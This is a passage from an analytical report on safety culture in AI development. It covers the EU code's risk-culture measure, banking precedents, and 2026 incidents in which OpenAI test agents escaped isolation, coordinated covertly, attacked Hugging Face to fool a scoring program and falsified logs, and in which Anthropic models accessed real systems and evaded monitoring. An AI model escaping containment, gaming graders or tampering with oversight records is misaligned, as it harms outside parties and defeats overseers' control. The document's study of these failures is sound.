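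Kierans and colleagues know that companies can produce safety documents without caring about safety, and they want record-keeping that encourages "a meaningful safety culture rather than superficial compliance". Their proposals include detailed templates for governance practices that show genuine organizational learning. These templates may help honest companies that do not know where to start, but they will also show less honest companies what to write to appear to be learning.

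Negligence law could push AI companies to have their safety culture assessed even if no regulator requires it. American courts can find a company negligent for omitting a reasonable precaution, even when the rest of its industry omits it too. In a 1932 case, a court held a tugboat's owners liable for lost cargo because the boat had no working radio receiver, although few tugboats had one. A receiver cost little compared with the cargo, which the owners could have saved by hearing a weather report. A court could apply the same reasoning to an AI company that refused to let anyone assess its safety culture, but it would first need some idea of how much harm such an assessment prevents.

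## Safety culture in regulators' and governments' guidance

European regulators have already written down what a careful AI company does about its culture, whereas a court deciding a negligence claim would have to work that out for itself. The EU's AI Act gives special duties to the companies behind the most capable general-purpose models, and a code of practice from July 2025 describes one way to fulfil them. Companies that sign the code's safety chapter promise to promote "a healthy risk culture", which covers staff attitudes and incentives towards risk. The term sounds like safety culture, but the drafters probably took it from banking rather than nuclear power, which affects both what signatories must do and what evidence supports it.

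### Measure 8.3 and its seven indicators

Independent experts drafted the code, and signing it is voluntary. The European Commission, in *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025), lists Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI among the signatories, along with xAI, which signed only the safety chapter. Signatories can show that they comply with the Act by following the code, while other companies must show compliance another way.

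The European Commission's *Safety & Security Chapter* deals with systemic risks, the Act's term for large-scale harms that the most advanced models could cause. Its eighth commitment is about how a company organizes itself to manage them. Measure 8.1 assigns responsibilities from the board down, Measure 8.2 covers staff, money, information and computing power, and Measure 8.3 covers culture. Under Measure 8.3, signatories must take "appropriate measures" to ensure that the people responsible for systemic risk take a "reasoned and balanced approach" to it. The drafters give seven examples of what would indicate a healthy culture:

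| Example indicator | What it mainly records | An event that would test it |
|---|---|---|
| Leaders set the tone, for instance by explaining the company's safety framework to staff | Procedure | Leaders followed the framework when it delayed a product |
| Staff can challenge decisions about systemic risk | Procedure | A challenge changed a decision |
| Incentives and independence discourage excessive risk-taking and biased assessments | Procedure | Staff who reported bad test results kept their bonuses |
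| Anonymous surveys find that staff know the reporting channels, understand the framework and are comfortable raising concerns | Opinion | Staff who had concerns reported them |
| Staff use internal reporting channels, and the company acts on reports | Events | The indicator already concerns events |
| The company tells workers about its whistleblower policy every year | Procedure | A whistleblower received the promised protection |
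| The company does not retaliate against people who report systemic risks to the authorities | Events | The indicator already concerns events |

Most of these indicators record what a company has set up. Anyone can confirm that a company sent out its whistleblower policy last year, but this reveals little about what would happen to a whistleblower. Similarly, a chief executive could explain the safety framework to staff in a single email. Knowing whether the executive followed the framework when a launch was at stake would be more informative.

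The survey is the only indicator that records opinions, and the closest to the research on safety climate, which found only modest correlations between survey scores and safety. The measure sets no minimum response rate. If 30 per cent of staff respond, as in the FAA's 2022 survey, and 90 per cent of them say they are comfortable raising concerns, the true share among all staff could be anywhere from 27 to 97 per cent. An average can also hide problems among the staff whose concerns matter most. In a company of 500, all 40 people who test models for dangerous abilities could be afraid to speak up, and a survey that everyone answered could still show that 92 per cent of staff were comfortable.

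The indicator on reporting channels is more useful because an assessor can follow individual reports to see who read each one, how long they took to answer, and what changed. The number of reports means little by itself, since staff who are frightened file few reports.

The assessor could also check what happened to the careers of people who reported concerns to the authorities. But a company would pass this test automatically if nobody had ever done so. The test also misses cases where a manager punishes an engineer for complaining internally, even though the reporting channels depend on internal complaints.

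None of the seven indicators is compulsory. Under the code's glossary, a list that begins with "including" is a minimum, and Measure 8.2 uses a form of that word for its list of resources. But the code introduces the culture indicators as "examples" and joins them with "and/or". A signatory could therefore argue that it has a healthy risk culture because it meets a few of them, or because of something not on the list.

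Measure 8.3 cites no research on accidents or culture. The code is much stricter about evidence from tests of AI models, which must be reproducible and must predict how a model behaves outside the test environment. The glossary also mentions large enough samples and controls for confounding variables. Measures to promote culture need only be "appropriate", which can mean that they follow best practice. The glossary defines best practice as the methods that providers of these models accept as the best way to assess and reduce risk. If every signatory came to rely on a yearly email and a staff survey, these could become best practice without anyone showing that they prevent harm.

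### How the wording changed

The European Commission published the first draft of the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice in November 2024. Its governance rules covered incident reporting, whistleblowing, and executives' and board members' responsibility for risk, but not risk culture. The *Second Draft General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*, published a month later, only encouraged signatories to promote a healthy risk culture. The drafters explained that stakeholders had suggested it. They also proposed performance indicators for the commitment that included this provision, such as whether a company had a chief risk officer, but none measured culture.

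In March 2025, the European Commission's *Third Draft of the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* turned the encouragement into a duty. It added staff surveys and reporting channels to the signs of a healthy culture, and it offered companies a shortcut. A company would count as compliant if it followed either of two existing sets of guidance:

- relevant parts of ISO 31000, an international standard for risk management, together with ISO/IEC 23894, which applies it to AI;
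- GOVERN 4, a section of the AI Risk Management Framework from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST).

The drafters said that stakeholders had often asked which standards they could use to demonstrate compliance. However, the American and European texts differ in the attitude to risk they recommend. Under GOVERN 4, organizations should foster a "safety-first mindset", whereas under the March draft, staff were to be neither risk-seeking nor risk-averse. A company that puts safety first will often be risk-averse, yet under the March draft it could have satisfied the European measure by following the American guidance.

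The final code dropped the shortcut, which was probably an improvement, since a company can adopt a general standard without changing how its staff behave. The recitals still let signatories rely on international standards to the extent that these cover the same subjects. But the code does not replace the shortcut, so a company cannot know when it has done enough to comply. Measure 8.1, by contrast, still lists conditions that are sufficient for compliance, such as giving responsibility for monitoring risk to an executive who does not also run research or products.

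Two other changes weakened the text. The December and March drafts suggested rewarding staff for cautious behaviour and for flagging risks. The final code mentions incentives but not rewards, although it adds that people who assess risk need enough independence. The March draft also included a separate commitment not to retaliate against workers who took information to the authorities. The final version describes retaliation in more detail, covering demotion, bad evaluations and hostile workplaces, but lists not retaliating only as an example of a healthy culture. EU whistleblower law applies regardless of the code, but the experts who chaired the drafting thought existing legal protection too limited. They asked the AI Office, the Commission unit that supervises these models, to set up a dedicated channel for whistleblowers.

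The drafting also weakened the reporting of near misses, and this change moved the code further from high-reliability research than any other. Weick and Sutcliffe put attention to near misses first among their principles, and the November draft required companies to report them to the AI Office alongside serious incidents. By March, companies had to mention a near miss only when reporting a similar serious incident that followed. The final code lists near misses as one example of the patterns that a company should describe if they seem connected to a serious incident. The AI Office may therefore never hear about a near miss that leads to nothing worse, even though it could learn the most from such cases with the least harm.

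### A vocabulary from banking

The Financial Stability Board (FSB) coordinates financial regulation between countries. After the 2008 financial crisis, it wanted bank supervisors to look at attitudes as well as capital and risk models. Its consultation paper, *Guidance on Supervisory Interaction with Financial Institutions on Risk Culture* (2013), proposed four indicators of a sound risk culture: tone from the top, accountability, effective challenge and incentives. The final guidance changed "effective challenge" to "effective communication and challenge", according to Regulation Tomorrow's *FSB framework for assessing risk culture and progress report on enhanced supervision* (2014).

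The EU's December draft used the same phrase. It described a healthy risk culture as setting the tone from the top, allowing effective communication and challenge, and giving people incentives that discourage excessive risk-taking. These match three of the board's four headings, and the rest of the commitment covered the fourth, accountability. The draft does not cite the board, so the link is an inference, but such close agreement is unlikely to be a coincidence. The commitment did cite the Institute of Internal Auditors' Three Lines model, which separates the managers who take risks, the staff who monitor those risks, and the auditors who check both.

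The origin of the surveys and reporting channels is less clear. Nuclear regulators use staff surveys, and the IAEA wants employees to be able to raise concerns without fear. But the FSB's paper also mentions employee surveys and internal reporting as ways for a bank to assess its own culture, so the drafters could have found both ideas there without reading any safety research.

Because of this history, some criticisms of safety research don't apply to Measure 8.3. Its drafters didn't rely on the aircraft carrier studies or on Perrow's theory, so the case for the measure doesn't depend on whether the carriers were a fair sample or whether the theory is falsifiable. Any weaknesses in the case for risk culture in banks, however, also weaken the case for the measure.

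The FSB's paper offers little evidence for that case. It draws on supervisors' experience and on talks with banks, insurers and consultants such as KPMG and McKinsey. It reports that failures in risk culture "are often considered" a root cause of the financial crisis. The Financial Stability Board (2014) dropped this qualification in its April 2014 press release about the final guidance, stating that weaknesses in risk culture "were a root cause". Neither passage compares banks that failed with banks that survived.

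The board briefly drew on industries that safety researchers study, suggesting that banks appoint outside directors with experience in fields such as health care and nuclear energy, where the work generally requires a sound risk culture. But an industry that needs a sound risk culture may not have one, as the record of preventable harm in hospitals shows.

Banking also influenced the aim of Measure 8.3. The IAEA's definition of safety culture makes safety an overriding priority. Banks, however, earn money by taking risks, so their supervisors want them to take risks knowingly and within limits, and the EU code likewise calls for a "balanced" approach. Bank shareholders who gain from a risky loan also bear at least part of the loss, whereas an AI company could gain from releasing a model early while strangers bear nearly all the harm. A balance that looks reasonable inside the company may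 therefore be far too risky for everyone else. The code partly corrects for this by requiring companies to set criteria for acceptable risk, but the measure does not specify whose interests the people applying those criteria should balance.

### Compliance on paper

Researchers warned bank supervisors early on that their approach might reward paperwork. Ashby, Power and Palermo's response to *Guidance on Supervisory Interaction with Financial Institutions on Risk Culture* drew on 18 months of research in British banks and insurers, including more than 60 interviews, focus groups and workshops. They warned that surveys and similar tools give at best an indirect view of behaviour. In the worst cases they heard about, one firm appeared to have a better risk culture than another only because it documented its actions better. Staff can also neglect useful work to produce records for the regulator.

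The FSB had foreseen part of this problem. It told supervisors to gather evidence from all their dealings with a bank, so that banks would not treat culture as a compliance exercise. But it also told them to consider how willing a bank was to document its culture, which favours banks with the best paperwork.

Ashby and colleagues also questioned two ideas that later entered the EU code. They thought regulators overstated the importance of tone from the top, and noted that Weick and Sutcliffe's view of culture is much less hierarchical, though their own research was inconclusive on this point. They also reported that keeping risk staff independent can backfire. Many risk managers told them that business managers were more open with colleagues who worked alongside them, and that risk staff who kept their distance had less influence on early decisions. In the airline they studied for comparison,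 the two groups worked very closely together.

These objections deserve some weight, but they come largely from the firms that supervisors were trying to change. A manager who says that the company's culture was fine until the regulator asked for documents may be right, or may just dislike supervision. The researchers also found firms, especially banks, that were happy to cooperate, and they did not want regulators to ignore culture. Their argument that high risks are "nothing to be feared" if the returns are sufficient is also hard to apply to AI, because it assumes that whoever takes the risk can pay for the losses. Banks could not cover their losses in 2008 and governments had to rescue them, and no AI company could pay for the damage from a pandemic.

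An AI company could meet most of the seven indicators quite easily, even with a poor safety culture. It could send its staff the framework and the whistleblower policy, invite challenges at a meeting where nobody dares to make one, and run a survey after a good month. A company with an excellent culture might do the same things, so a supervisor who looked only at these could hardly tell the two companies apart.

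Measure 8.3 would also be difficult to enforce. European officials would have to argue that a company had not promoted a healthy culture, and the company could point to several of the code's own examples as proof that it had. California, by contrast, can fine a large developer for violating its own safety framework, so officials there can look for a specific promise that the developer broke.

### What the AI Office can check

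The Commission's enforcement powers over general-purpose models began on 2 August 2026, a year after the duties themselves. According to the Future of Life Institute's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025), the Commission can request information, get access to models and recall them. Measure 10.1 of the code requires signatories to keep track of the processes and key decisions in managing systemic risk, so that they can show the AI Office they are following the code.

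These records could help the AI Office examine how a company behaves in practice. It could select a recent release and ask who objected to it, how managers responded, and whether the objectors still worked there. It could also use a better indicator from the FSB, which wanted boards to monitor how quickly managers dealt with problems raised by auditors and supervisors. A company that doesn't care about risk would find it harder to fix problems quickly for years than to hold a training day. The AI Office would still depend on the company's own records, and a company that ignored a warning may not have recorded it as part of a key decision.

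Regulators need staff to assess safety culture. The chairs of the safety chapter assumed that only about 5 to 15 companies would fall under its rules, and they supported expanding the AI Office's safety unit to 100 staff. They wanted the recruits to be technical experts, which makes sense for testing models, but such experts may be no better than anyone else at telling whether employees are afraid of their boss. In some countries, bank supervisors who assess culture have also hired or consulted behavioural psychologists.

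### Requiring a practice before anyone has proved it

Regulators often have to act before the evidence is complete, so the code's recitals apply the precautionary principle to risks that scientists cannot yet assess fully because data are missing or poor. The principle supports taking a possible disaster seriously before anyone has proved it will happen, but it doesn't show that a given precaution works. A company that spends effort on useless precautions has less left for useful ones.

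A better defence of Measure 8.3 is that most of its examples are easy to adopt and make sense without any theory of accidents. If a researcher's bonus depends on releasing a model, the researcher has a reason to underestimate its dangers. If a company punishes people who talk to the regulator, the regulator will hear less. A government can act on both points without a controlled trial, just as it can bar judges from hearing their relatives' cases without one.

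This defence is strongest for whistleblower protection and weakest for the survey, which is useful only if the answers reflect what people would do when it matters. Its strength also depends on how much a regulator infers from the indicators. The code's approach is sensible because its four-step process for deciding whether a model's risks are acceptable does not include the company's culture, so a flattering survey cannot make up for a bad test result. *Affirmative safety* would count a good culture score as part of the case for releasing a model, so it needs much stronger evidence than the code does.

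The International AI Safety Report 2026, a review by a large group of experts led by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, concludes that evidence on the real-world effectiveness of AI risk management "remains limited". Bengio also chaired one of the groups that drafted the code, but its recitals make only a milder admission, that finding the most effective methods for AI safety "remains an evolving challenge".

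Both statements concern whether AI companies' measures reduce harm in practice, which is an important gap in the evidence. Neither addresses how well similar measures worked in banks, hospitals or nuclear plants, so a reader could accept both and still believe that older industries had proved the value of a good culture.

The AI Office is well placed to collect better evidence. The chairs suggested reviewing the code about every two years. Before the first review, officials could ask each signatory for survey results by team, the time taken to resolve each internal report, and counts of near misses and serious incidents. They could then check whether teams with better survey answers also resolve problems faster. If those teams do not, the drafters could replace the survey on the list with resolution times.

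## What AI companies' own frameworks and incident reports say

AI companies voluntarily publish a good deal about accidents. Each of the largest developers has a frontier safety framework, which is its policy for testing its most capable models for severe risks and acting on the results. In the summer of 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic also had to explain how their models had broken into other organizations' computers. In their main accounts, neither company mentioned Perrow, high-reliability organizations or safety culture. But both adopted practices that accident researchers would recognize, and OpenAI later openly borrowed one from other industries.

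### What the frameworks cover

METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025), by a research organization that tests AI models for dangerous abilities, compares the frameworks of 12 companies as they stood in December 2025. For five of the largest developers, it lists these versions and conditions for halting:

| Company | Framework | Conditions for halting deployment | Conditions for halting development |
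|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Responsible Scaling Policy, v2.2 | Yes | Yes |
| OpenAI | Preparedness Framework, Version 2 | Yes | Yes |
| Google DeepMind | Frontier Safety Framework, Version 3.0 | Yes | Yes |
| Meta | Frontier AI Framework | Yes | Yes |
| xAI | Risk Management Framework | Yes | Not listed |

METR quotes five passages in which companies explain their danger thresholds. None mentions Perrow, normal accidents, high reliability, safety culture or normalization of deviance. The passages are mostly about what a model can do, such as helping someone carry out a cyberattack. The finding is narrow because a company would be more likely to discuss culture in a section on governance.

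METR's list of nine common elements includes protecting models from theft, limiting how people can use them, and holding the company accountable for following its policy. All five companies have these three elements, so they use several layers of protection whether or not they cite a theory for it. The list does not include near-miss reporting, protection for staff who raise concerns, or safety culture. Individual frameworks may still cover them, and the SaferAI raters gave Anthropic a high mark for its whistleblowing procedures.

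The conditions for halting resemble the HRO practice of letting anyone stop dangerous work, but they apply to decisions made higher in the organization. Meta promises to stop development if a model reaches its critical risk threshold and the company cannot reduce the risk, a decision managers would make with a test result in front of them. On the aircraft carriers, even the lowest-ranking sailor could abort a landing if they saw something wrong. An excellent rule about halting development could still leave an engineer on night duty unsure whether to end a suspicious test.

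Anthropic replaced its safety framework in February 2026 and dropped its pledge to pause development when safeguards fall short. Its *Frontier Safety Roadmap* lists security, safeguards, alignment and policy as the areas that most need improvement. OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules, according to eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach ‘Critical’ Cyber Threshold* (2026).

In May 2026, OpenAI also published a *Frontier Governance Framework* to show how it complies with Californian and European law. OpenAI says its approach draws on risk management standards such as ISO 42001, which belong to the same family as the standards in the EU code's March draft. The framework covers models that OpenAI has released and, in some cases, models it uses internally. The model mainly responsible for OpenAI's worst known incident, which happened two months later, was a research prototype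 that the company never intended to release.

### The attack on Hugging Face

In July 2026, OpenAI was testing its models' hacking ability on a set of problems called ExploitGym. It ran the models as agents, which work through many-step tasks by themselves. The agents were supposed to be isolated from the internet and from each other, and OpenAI had switched off some safeguards to see what they could do. According to METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), about 1,200 agents found a way to exchange messages. About 700 of them then attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. According to Forlini's *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face* (2026), OpenAI did not know about the breach until a week after it happened.

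OpenAI's *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report*, published in August, describes several earlier signs of trouble:

| Date in 2026 | What staff noticed | What they did |
|---|---|---|
| About 26 May | An internal team saw an agent using an improvised message board, and cases of forbidden internet access | No response described |
| 27 June | After a security alert, responders traced the activity to an ExploitGym test and found agents using a message board | On-call staff advised that they did not need to stop the test |
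| 5 July | After an internal service failed, responders found that somebody had taken administrator-level control of it | They took the service offline, revoked the agents' credentials and added protections |
| 19 July | A security tool raised an alert about unusual activity | They investigated, stopped the ExploitGym tests and linked the activity to Hugging Face the next day |

OpenAI restarted its hacking tests on 7 July, two days after the service went offline. The attack on Hugging Face peaked between 11 and 13 July.

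OpenAI attributes the agents' behaviour to a "rare and unexpected confluence of events": some tasks were impossible, the models kept working on them for a very long time, and messages from other agents drew them away from their goal. It also blames previously unknown flaws in the software meant to contain the agents. OpenAI says much less about its own management. It concedes that, with hindsight, some early signals could have triggered an earlier response, and says it is separately reviewing how it responds to such incidents. It does not name any accident theory or cite lessons from other industries in its analysis.

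METR's investigation is the main independent check on this account. Two of its staff and a researcher from Redwood Research, another AI safety group, spent six days at OpenAI and used AI to help analyse about 1,300 transcripts of the agents' work. They agreed that impossible tasks had led many agents to look for ways to cheat, but disagreed with OpenAI's description of the attack as an attempt to steal solutions. According to METR, the agents could already produce the answers within hours of making contact, and attacked mainly to find out how the scoring program worked so that they could fool it. If METR is right, hiding the solutions better would not have prevented the attack.

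The two accounts also seem to differ about tampering. OpenAI says it saw attempts to manipulate records, but that none affected the logs used by its graders and monitors. METR found small falsifications in about 7 per cent of the transcripts it evaluated. The two statements may refer to different logs, but OpenAI should explain the apparent discrepancy, since its plans for preventing another attack rely heavily on monitoring.

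METR could not check how OpenAI had handled the warnings. Greenblatt (2026), in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, explains that the agreed scope excluded the effectiveness of OpenAI's safeguards, its own investigation and its planned remedies. OpenAI could also remove non-public information from METR's report, although METR says the report discloses any important removals. The public therefore has an independent account of what the agents did in July, but only OpenAI's account of what its staff did in May and June.

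### Was it a system accident?

Parts of the story fit Perrow's theory well. OpenAI meant each agent to work alone, but the agents shared an internal service that supplied them with software. Nobody had designed the service to carry messages, making it the kind of unplanned connection Perrow associated with interactive complexity. OpenAI used the service partly to keep its test machines from contacting outside sites directly, but it became the machines' main route to the internet. This fits Perrow's and Sagan's warnings that safety devices can create new dangers.

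The attack also moved quickly, with the agents going from running commands on one Hugging Face machine to controlling several groups of machines in under 13 hours. But unlike the operators of a tightly coupled system, an AI company can pause a test to think. The speed left OpenAI little time to respond during the attack, but an internal team had seen an agent using a message board more than six weeks earlier.

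Whether the interaction was unforeseen depends on how one describes it. OpenAI could not have predicted the exact route the agents took in July, because they used a new way of exchanging messages and a previously unknown software flaw. But its staff had already seen agents communicate without permission and reach the internet in May. Silvast and Kelman's complaint about redrawing the boundaries of an accident applies here. Perhaps nobody could reasonably have foreseen the first improvised messages in the spring, but by July OpenAI knew of the general danger.

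Judging by OpenAI's own figures, this combination of conditions also looks less rare than OpenAI claims. Of the 898 ExploitGym tasks, 198 (22 per cent) had never been solved by any model, and these made up 93 per cent of the tasks that agents discussed on the message board. OpenAI had deliberately trained the main model to be persistent and to collaborate with other agents. The three conditions were also connected, since a persistent agent with an impossible task has more time to look for another way to score and can turn to other agents for help.

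Scale also matters, because behaviour that is very unlikely in one test can be likely across a company's whole testing programme. METR reports that OpenAI launched tens of thousands of agents. If each agent independently had a 1 in 10,000 chance of starting a message board, the chance that at least one of 20,000 agents would do so is about 86 per cent. Once the board exists, other agents only have to find it.

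Perrow's theory also omits an important feature of the OpenAI case, in which agents searched for weaknesses and told each other what they found. The small failures at Three Mile Island combined by chance. This difference affects the value of layered defences, one of OpenAI's main remedies. If three barriers each fail one time in ten, independently of each other, all three will fail together one time in a thousand. That calculation is of little use for agents that can try a barrier thousands of times and share whatever works. OpenAI does specify that its layers must be independent, and it plans to have its own models attack them regularly. It has also removed the shared service from that part of its research system, which is closer to Leveson's advice to remove a hazard rather than add barriers around it.

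Whether this was a system accident depends on what OpenAI's engineers understood on 7 July. The second escape would be closer to a system accident if they had good reason to think their repairs would stop agents from communicating. If nobody had asked whether agents could communicate another way, the engineers had overlooked a danger the company had already seen.

### Was it a failure of management?

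The best evidence for this reading is that warnings reached OpenAI's staff in time for them to act. Responders found the message board on 27 June, yet OpenAI says that on 5 and 6 July the board's existence was "not apparent to leaders responsible for incident detection and response". Either the information didn't reach those leaders, or it reached them without its significance being clear. They dealt with a compromised service but should also have asked why agents were exchanging messages. They repaired the service, the tests resumed, and agents were back on the internet by the early hours of 8 July.

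HRO writers would recognize this as a failure to treat an odd event as a warning. A hacking test is supposed to produce alerts that look like hacking, so staff could easily have taken the 27 June alert as a sign that the test was working. This is a guess, because OpenAI does not give the reasons for the staff's advice.

OpenAI also had precautions it was not using in these tests. In preliminary experiments after the attack, it gave the model the instructions and software used in its public products, and the model's tendency to break into other systems during the hacking test fell by a factor of more than 100 in some cases. OpenAI also says that its current monitoring, which checks agents' written reasoning, would have alerted the security team more than a day before the breach. Before the attack, the company had used this kind of monitoring mainly on internal coding work and not on research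 tests.

These results suggest that the attack was preventable, but they come from experiments that OpenAI designed after it knew what to look for. OpenAI does not report how often the monitor raises false alarms. If the monitor wrongly flagged 1 per cent of harmless runs, and the company carried out 100,000 such runs a week, staff would have to investigate 1,000 false alarms a week and might soon start dismissing them. A claim that a monitor "would have caught" an attack is much more useful when reported with the monitor's false alarm rate.

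Some outsiders have drawn harsher conclusions. IANS's *OpenAI's Postmortem Recasts the Hugging Face Breach as an Incident Response Failure* (2026) points to significant gaps in monitoring and governance. David Robinson, who led the writing of OpenAI's safety reports until he left, has described the company's culture as "broken" and said it moved from one launch to the next without enough care, according to Engadget's *Former OpenAI employee says AI should be regulated like nuclear power plants*. This resembles the production pressure that Perrow blamed for many ordinary accidents, but Robinson was describing the company in general, so his criticism does not show that a deadline influenced the advice on 27 June.

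Even so, management failure is the best supported of the three readings of the July attack. The company had seen the danger, could stop the tests, and restarted them without understanding what the agents were doing. It is still unclear which managers or procedures were at fault. Investigators would need to know who could have stopped the test on 27 June, whom the responders told, and what the responders thought would happen to them or their colleagues' work if they stopped it unnecessarily.

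OpenAI's new rules deal with some of this by letting the staff on duty end an experiment if its monitors raise a severe alert. If staff cannot establish within 30 minutes that the alert is false, OpenAI expects them to pause the activity. This reverses the burden of proof, since staff now need a reason to let a suspicious test continue. It is also the closest OpenAI has come to the aircraft carriers' rule about aborting a landing. OpenAI is also centralizing its incident response, so it is trying to combine central and local control, which the Berkeley group thought possible and Perrow doubted. Whether this works will depend on how managers treat engineers who stop expensive tests over false alarms.

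### Did staff come to accept the warning signs?

The dates make normalization of deviance look plausible. Agents used the message board in May without disastrous results. Staff found it again in late June and let the test continue. After a more serious problem in July, they restarted the tests within two days. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) concludes that the company missed some signs and failed to act on others.

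In Vaughan's account of the Challenger disaster, engineers knew about the damaged seals, discussed them repeatedly and came to see them as an acceptable risk. OpenAI's staff could not have got used to much of their models' bad behaviour in the same way, because they missed it until they went back through old training records after the attack. The records showed that the main model had increasingly probed its surroundings and sent other agents information it was not supposed to share.

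OpenAI describes only two occasions before July when staff saw agents using the message board, which is too few to establish a trend, and different people may have been involved each time. On 5 July, staff treated the problem as a security incident and shut the service down, which also counts against gradual acceptance. *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes another case, in which OpenAI staff noticed new kinds of failure while using a model built for long tasks. They paused access to it until they had added safeguards.

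There is better evidence of a tolerant attitude towards cheating by models in general. OpenAI calls it a common problem and says that it has patched the vast majority of cases it has seen. It adds that the boundary is hard to draw, because companies sometimes want an intelligent agent to find shortcuts. Staff who see many harmless examples of cheating may well pay less attention to a dangerous one. But normalization of deviance requires a standard to slip over time, so the term doesn't fit a company that has always had a bad standard and tolerated some cheating.

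The company's records of earlier alerts could settle this. If in January responders stopped eight out of ten tests in which an agent tried to escape, but by June they stopped only two out of ten similar tests, that would be strong evidence of normalization. If they had stopped only two out of ten all along, the rule was too weak from the start. If they had never received this kind of alert before June, they may not have understood it.

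METR has asked companies to log such incidents systematically and investigate the most serious ones in depth, ideally with independent researchers, according to The Decoder. METR had already documented dozens of incidents across all the major AI companies. It would be especially valuable for the logs to record why staff allowed a test to continue, because people remember such decisions differently once they know the outcome. METR's proposal would bring AI closer to the near-miss reporting that HRO writers recommend and that successive drafts of the EU code weakened.

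### How Anthropic explained its own incidents

OpenAI's disclosure prompted Anthropic to look for similar problems, and it found three cases in which its models had gained unauthorized access to real computer systems during tests in an outside partner's environment. That environment was connected to the internet by mistake, although the models had been told it was not. In *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026), Anthropic blames "a failure of operational security" and two faults in the models: they explained away evidence that their targets were real, and they were willing to cause harm to complete a narrow task.

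This account emphasises specific faults more than complexity. Anthropic also admits that it had relied largely on one layer of defence, the configuration of the test environment, when it needed several. A wrong setting that lets a model reach the internet is a component failure in Perrow's terms, because anybody who had checked the connection could have understood and blocked the danger. Anthropic now asks its partners to check internet access before every test, state clearly what a model may do, and confirm that each task is solvable. No theory of accidents is needed to justify the last of these checks, which removes one of the conditions behind the OpenAI attack.

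Anthropic is more open than OpenAI about pressures inside the company. By spring 2026, it was creating training tasks faster than it could check them. Reviewers sometimes dismissed automated warnings as false alarms, so flawed tasks stayed in use longer. In April, the company froze all changes to its training tasks for about a month. It found problems with more than 10 per cent of the tasks and reinstated those only after fixing them. It also moved about 150 product engineers to security, reliability and privacy work. This suggests production pressure followed by a serious attempt to correct it, although the attempt overlooked tests run by outside partners.

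Outsiders have questioned how well Anthropic would have done without OpenAI's disclosure. A letter to the company from the office of US Representative Casar says that the earliest of the three incidents happened in April and went unnoticed for about three months. Anthropic began reviewing its test records on 23 July, two days after OpenAI went public. It later acknowledged that its pre-release checks "did not warn us that misalignment of this severity was present".

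Anthropic suspects that its work on training tasks may have prevented worse incidents. The absence of worse incidents would be weak evidence for this by itself, and HRO writers make the same kind of inference, but Anthropic also ran an experiment. It trained a model on 80 tasks it knew were vulnerable to cheating, then compared it with the same model before that training. In simulations, the retrained model attacked other systems and tried to evade monitoring, while the original did not misbehave to the same degree.

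The Berkeley group's studies of carriers and control centres had no such comparison. The experiment is good evidence that a large share of flawed training tasks can make a model dangerous. It does not show how many incidents Anthropic's checks prevented, because the company deliberately used a larger share of flawed tasks than a normal training run would contain. It also does not test whether the company's reviewers or managers respond well to warnings. AI companies can retrain a model under different conditions much more easily than they can repeat a year of their own operations.

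### Safety cases from aviation and nuclear power

In September 2026, OpenAI drew on other industries in *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*. It proposed that developers should have to document why it is safe to continue any frontier training run that uses reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from rewards, before they proceed. Ideally, these documents would become safety cases, which *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) defines as structured, defensible arguments that a system is acceptably safe to deploy in a particular setting. OpenAI would apply the idea earlier, during training.

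OpenAI says that it will be hard to make these arguments as rigorous for AI as for aviation or nuclear power, because of the "emergent complexity" of more capable models. OpenAI means that each new level of capability brings behaviour that is hard to predict, whereas Perrow was writing about parts that affect each other in unexpected ways. OpenAI acknowledges this limit to the analogy but still treats the cases made for aircraft and reactors as a standard to aim for, without giving evidence of how many accidents they prevented.

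A safety case could still have helped on 7 July, but only if warnings had reached the people writing or reviewing it. Before restarting the tests, someone would have had to argue in writing, with evidence, that agents could no longer communicate or reach the internet. A reviewer who had read the responders' notes from 27 June could have asked about the message board. But if nobody had passed those notes on, the author could have written a convincing case about the repaired service that left out the agents' cooperation.

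OpenAI has since tightened the restrictions. In *Managing frontier AI risk* (November 2026), it says that developers should train frontier models without live internet access, and that it requires a safety review before a model moves to the next stage of use. It now monitors every internal deployment in which a model can use tools. These measures do not depend on whether the Hugging Face attack was a system accident, a management failure or the result of slipping standards. Which explanation is right matters more for how OpenAI responds to the next warning, when its staff have to decide whether to stop.

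## Two 2026 papers that apply disaster research to AI development

When staff let a dangerous test continue, the way their company works may be more to blame than their own judgement. Barkett, Graham and colleagues (2026) argue in *The Normalization of Deviance in AI Development* that AI companies are predisposed to drift towards failure, however capable their models become, because they face the same pressures that preceded earlier disasters. They write that a company could complete every safety review and still drift, because the drift happens inside those reviews. In *Unsafe at any AUC*, Joshua Kroll and three colleagues also look for lessons in old disasters, but they start from Leveson's system safety and disagree with the first paper about what kind of danger AI poses.

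### Four mechanisms of drift

Barkett and colleagues take their central idea from Vaughan's study of the Challenger launch. In her account, the engineers and managers who approved the launch were competent and believed it was safe. Barkett and colleagues contrast this with the "amoral calculator" explanation, in which managers knowingly break a safety rule because they expect to gain more than they lose. A fine that may deter such managers will not deter someone who sees no danger.

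They describe four mechanisms:

| Mechanism | How it works | Main historical example | Claimed counterpart in AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Production pressure | Deadlines and competition make safety work look like an obstacle, until those urging caution have to prove the danger | Challenger | Competition between companies, and between the United States and China |
| False assurance from prior success | People take the absence of disaster as proof of safety | Challenger | Good test scores and releases without incident |
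| Structural secrecy | Division of labour and layers of management keep warnings from people who could act | Three Mile Island | Safety researchers' concerns do not reach or influence release decisions |
| Erosion of independent oversight | Regulators gradually come to cooperate with companies instead of checking them | Boeing 737 MAX | Companies write, apply and enforce their own safety policies |

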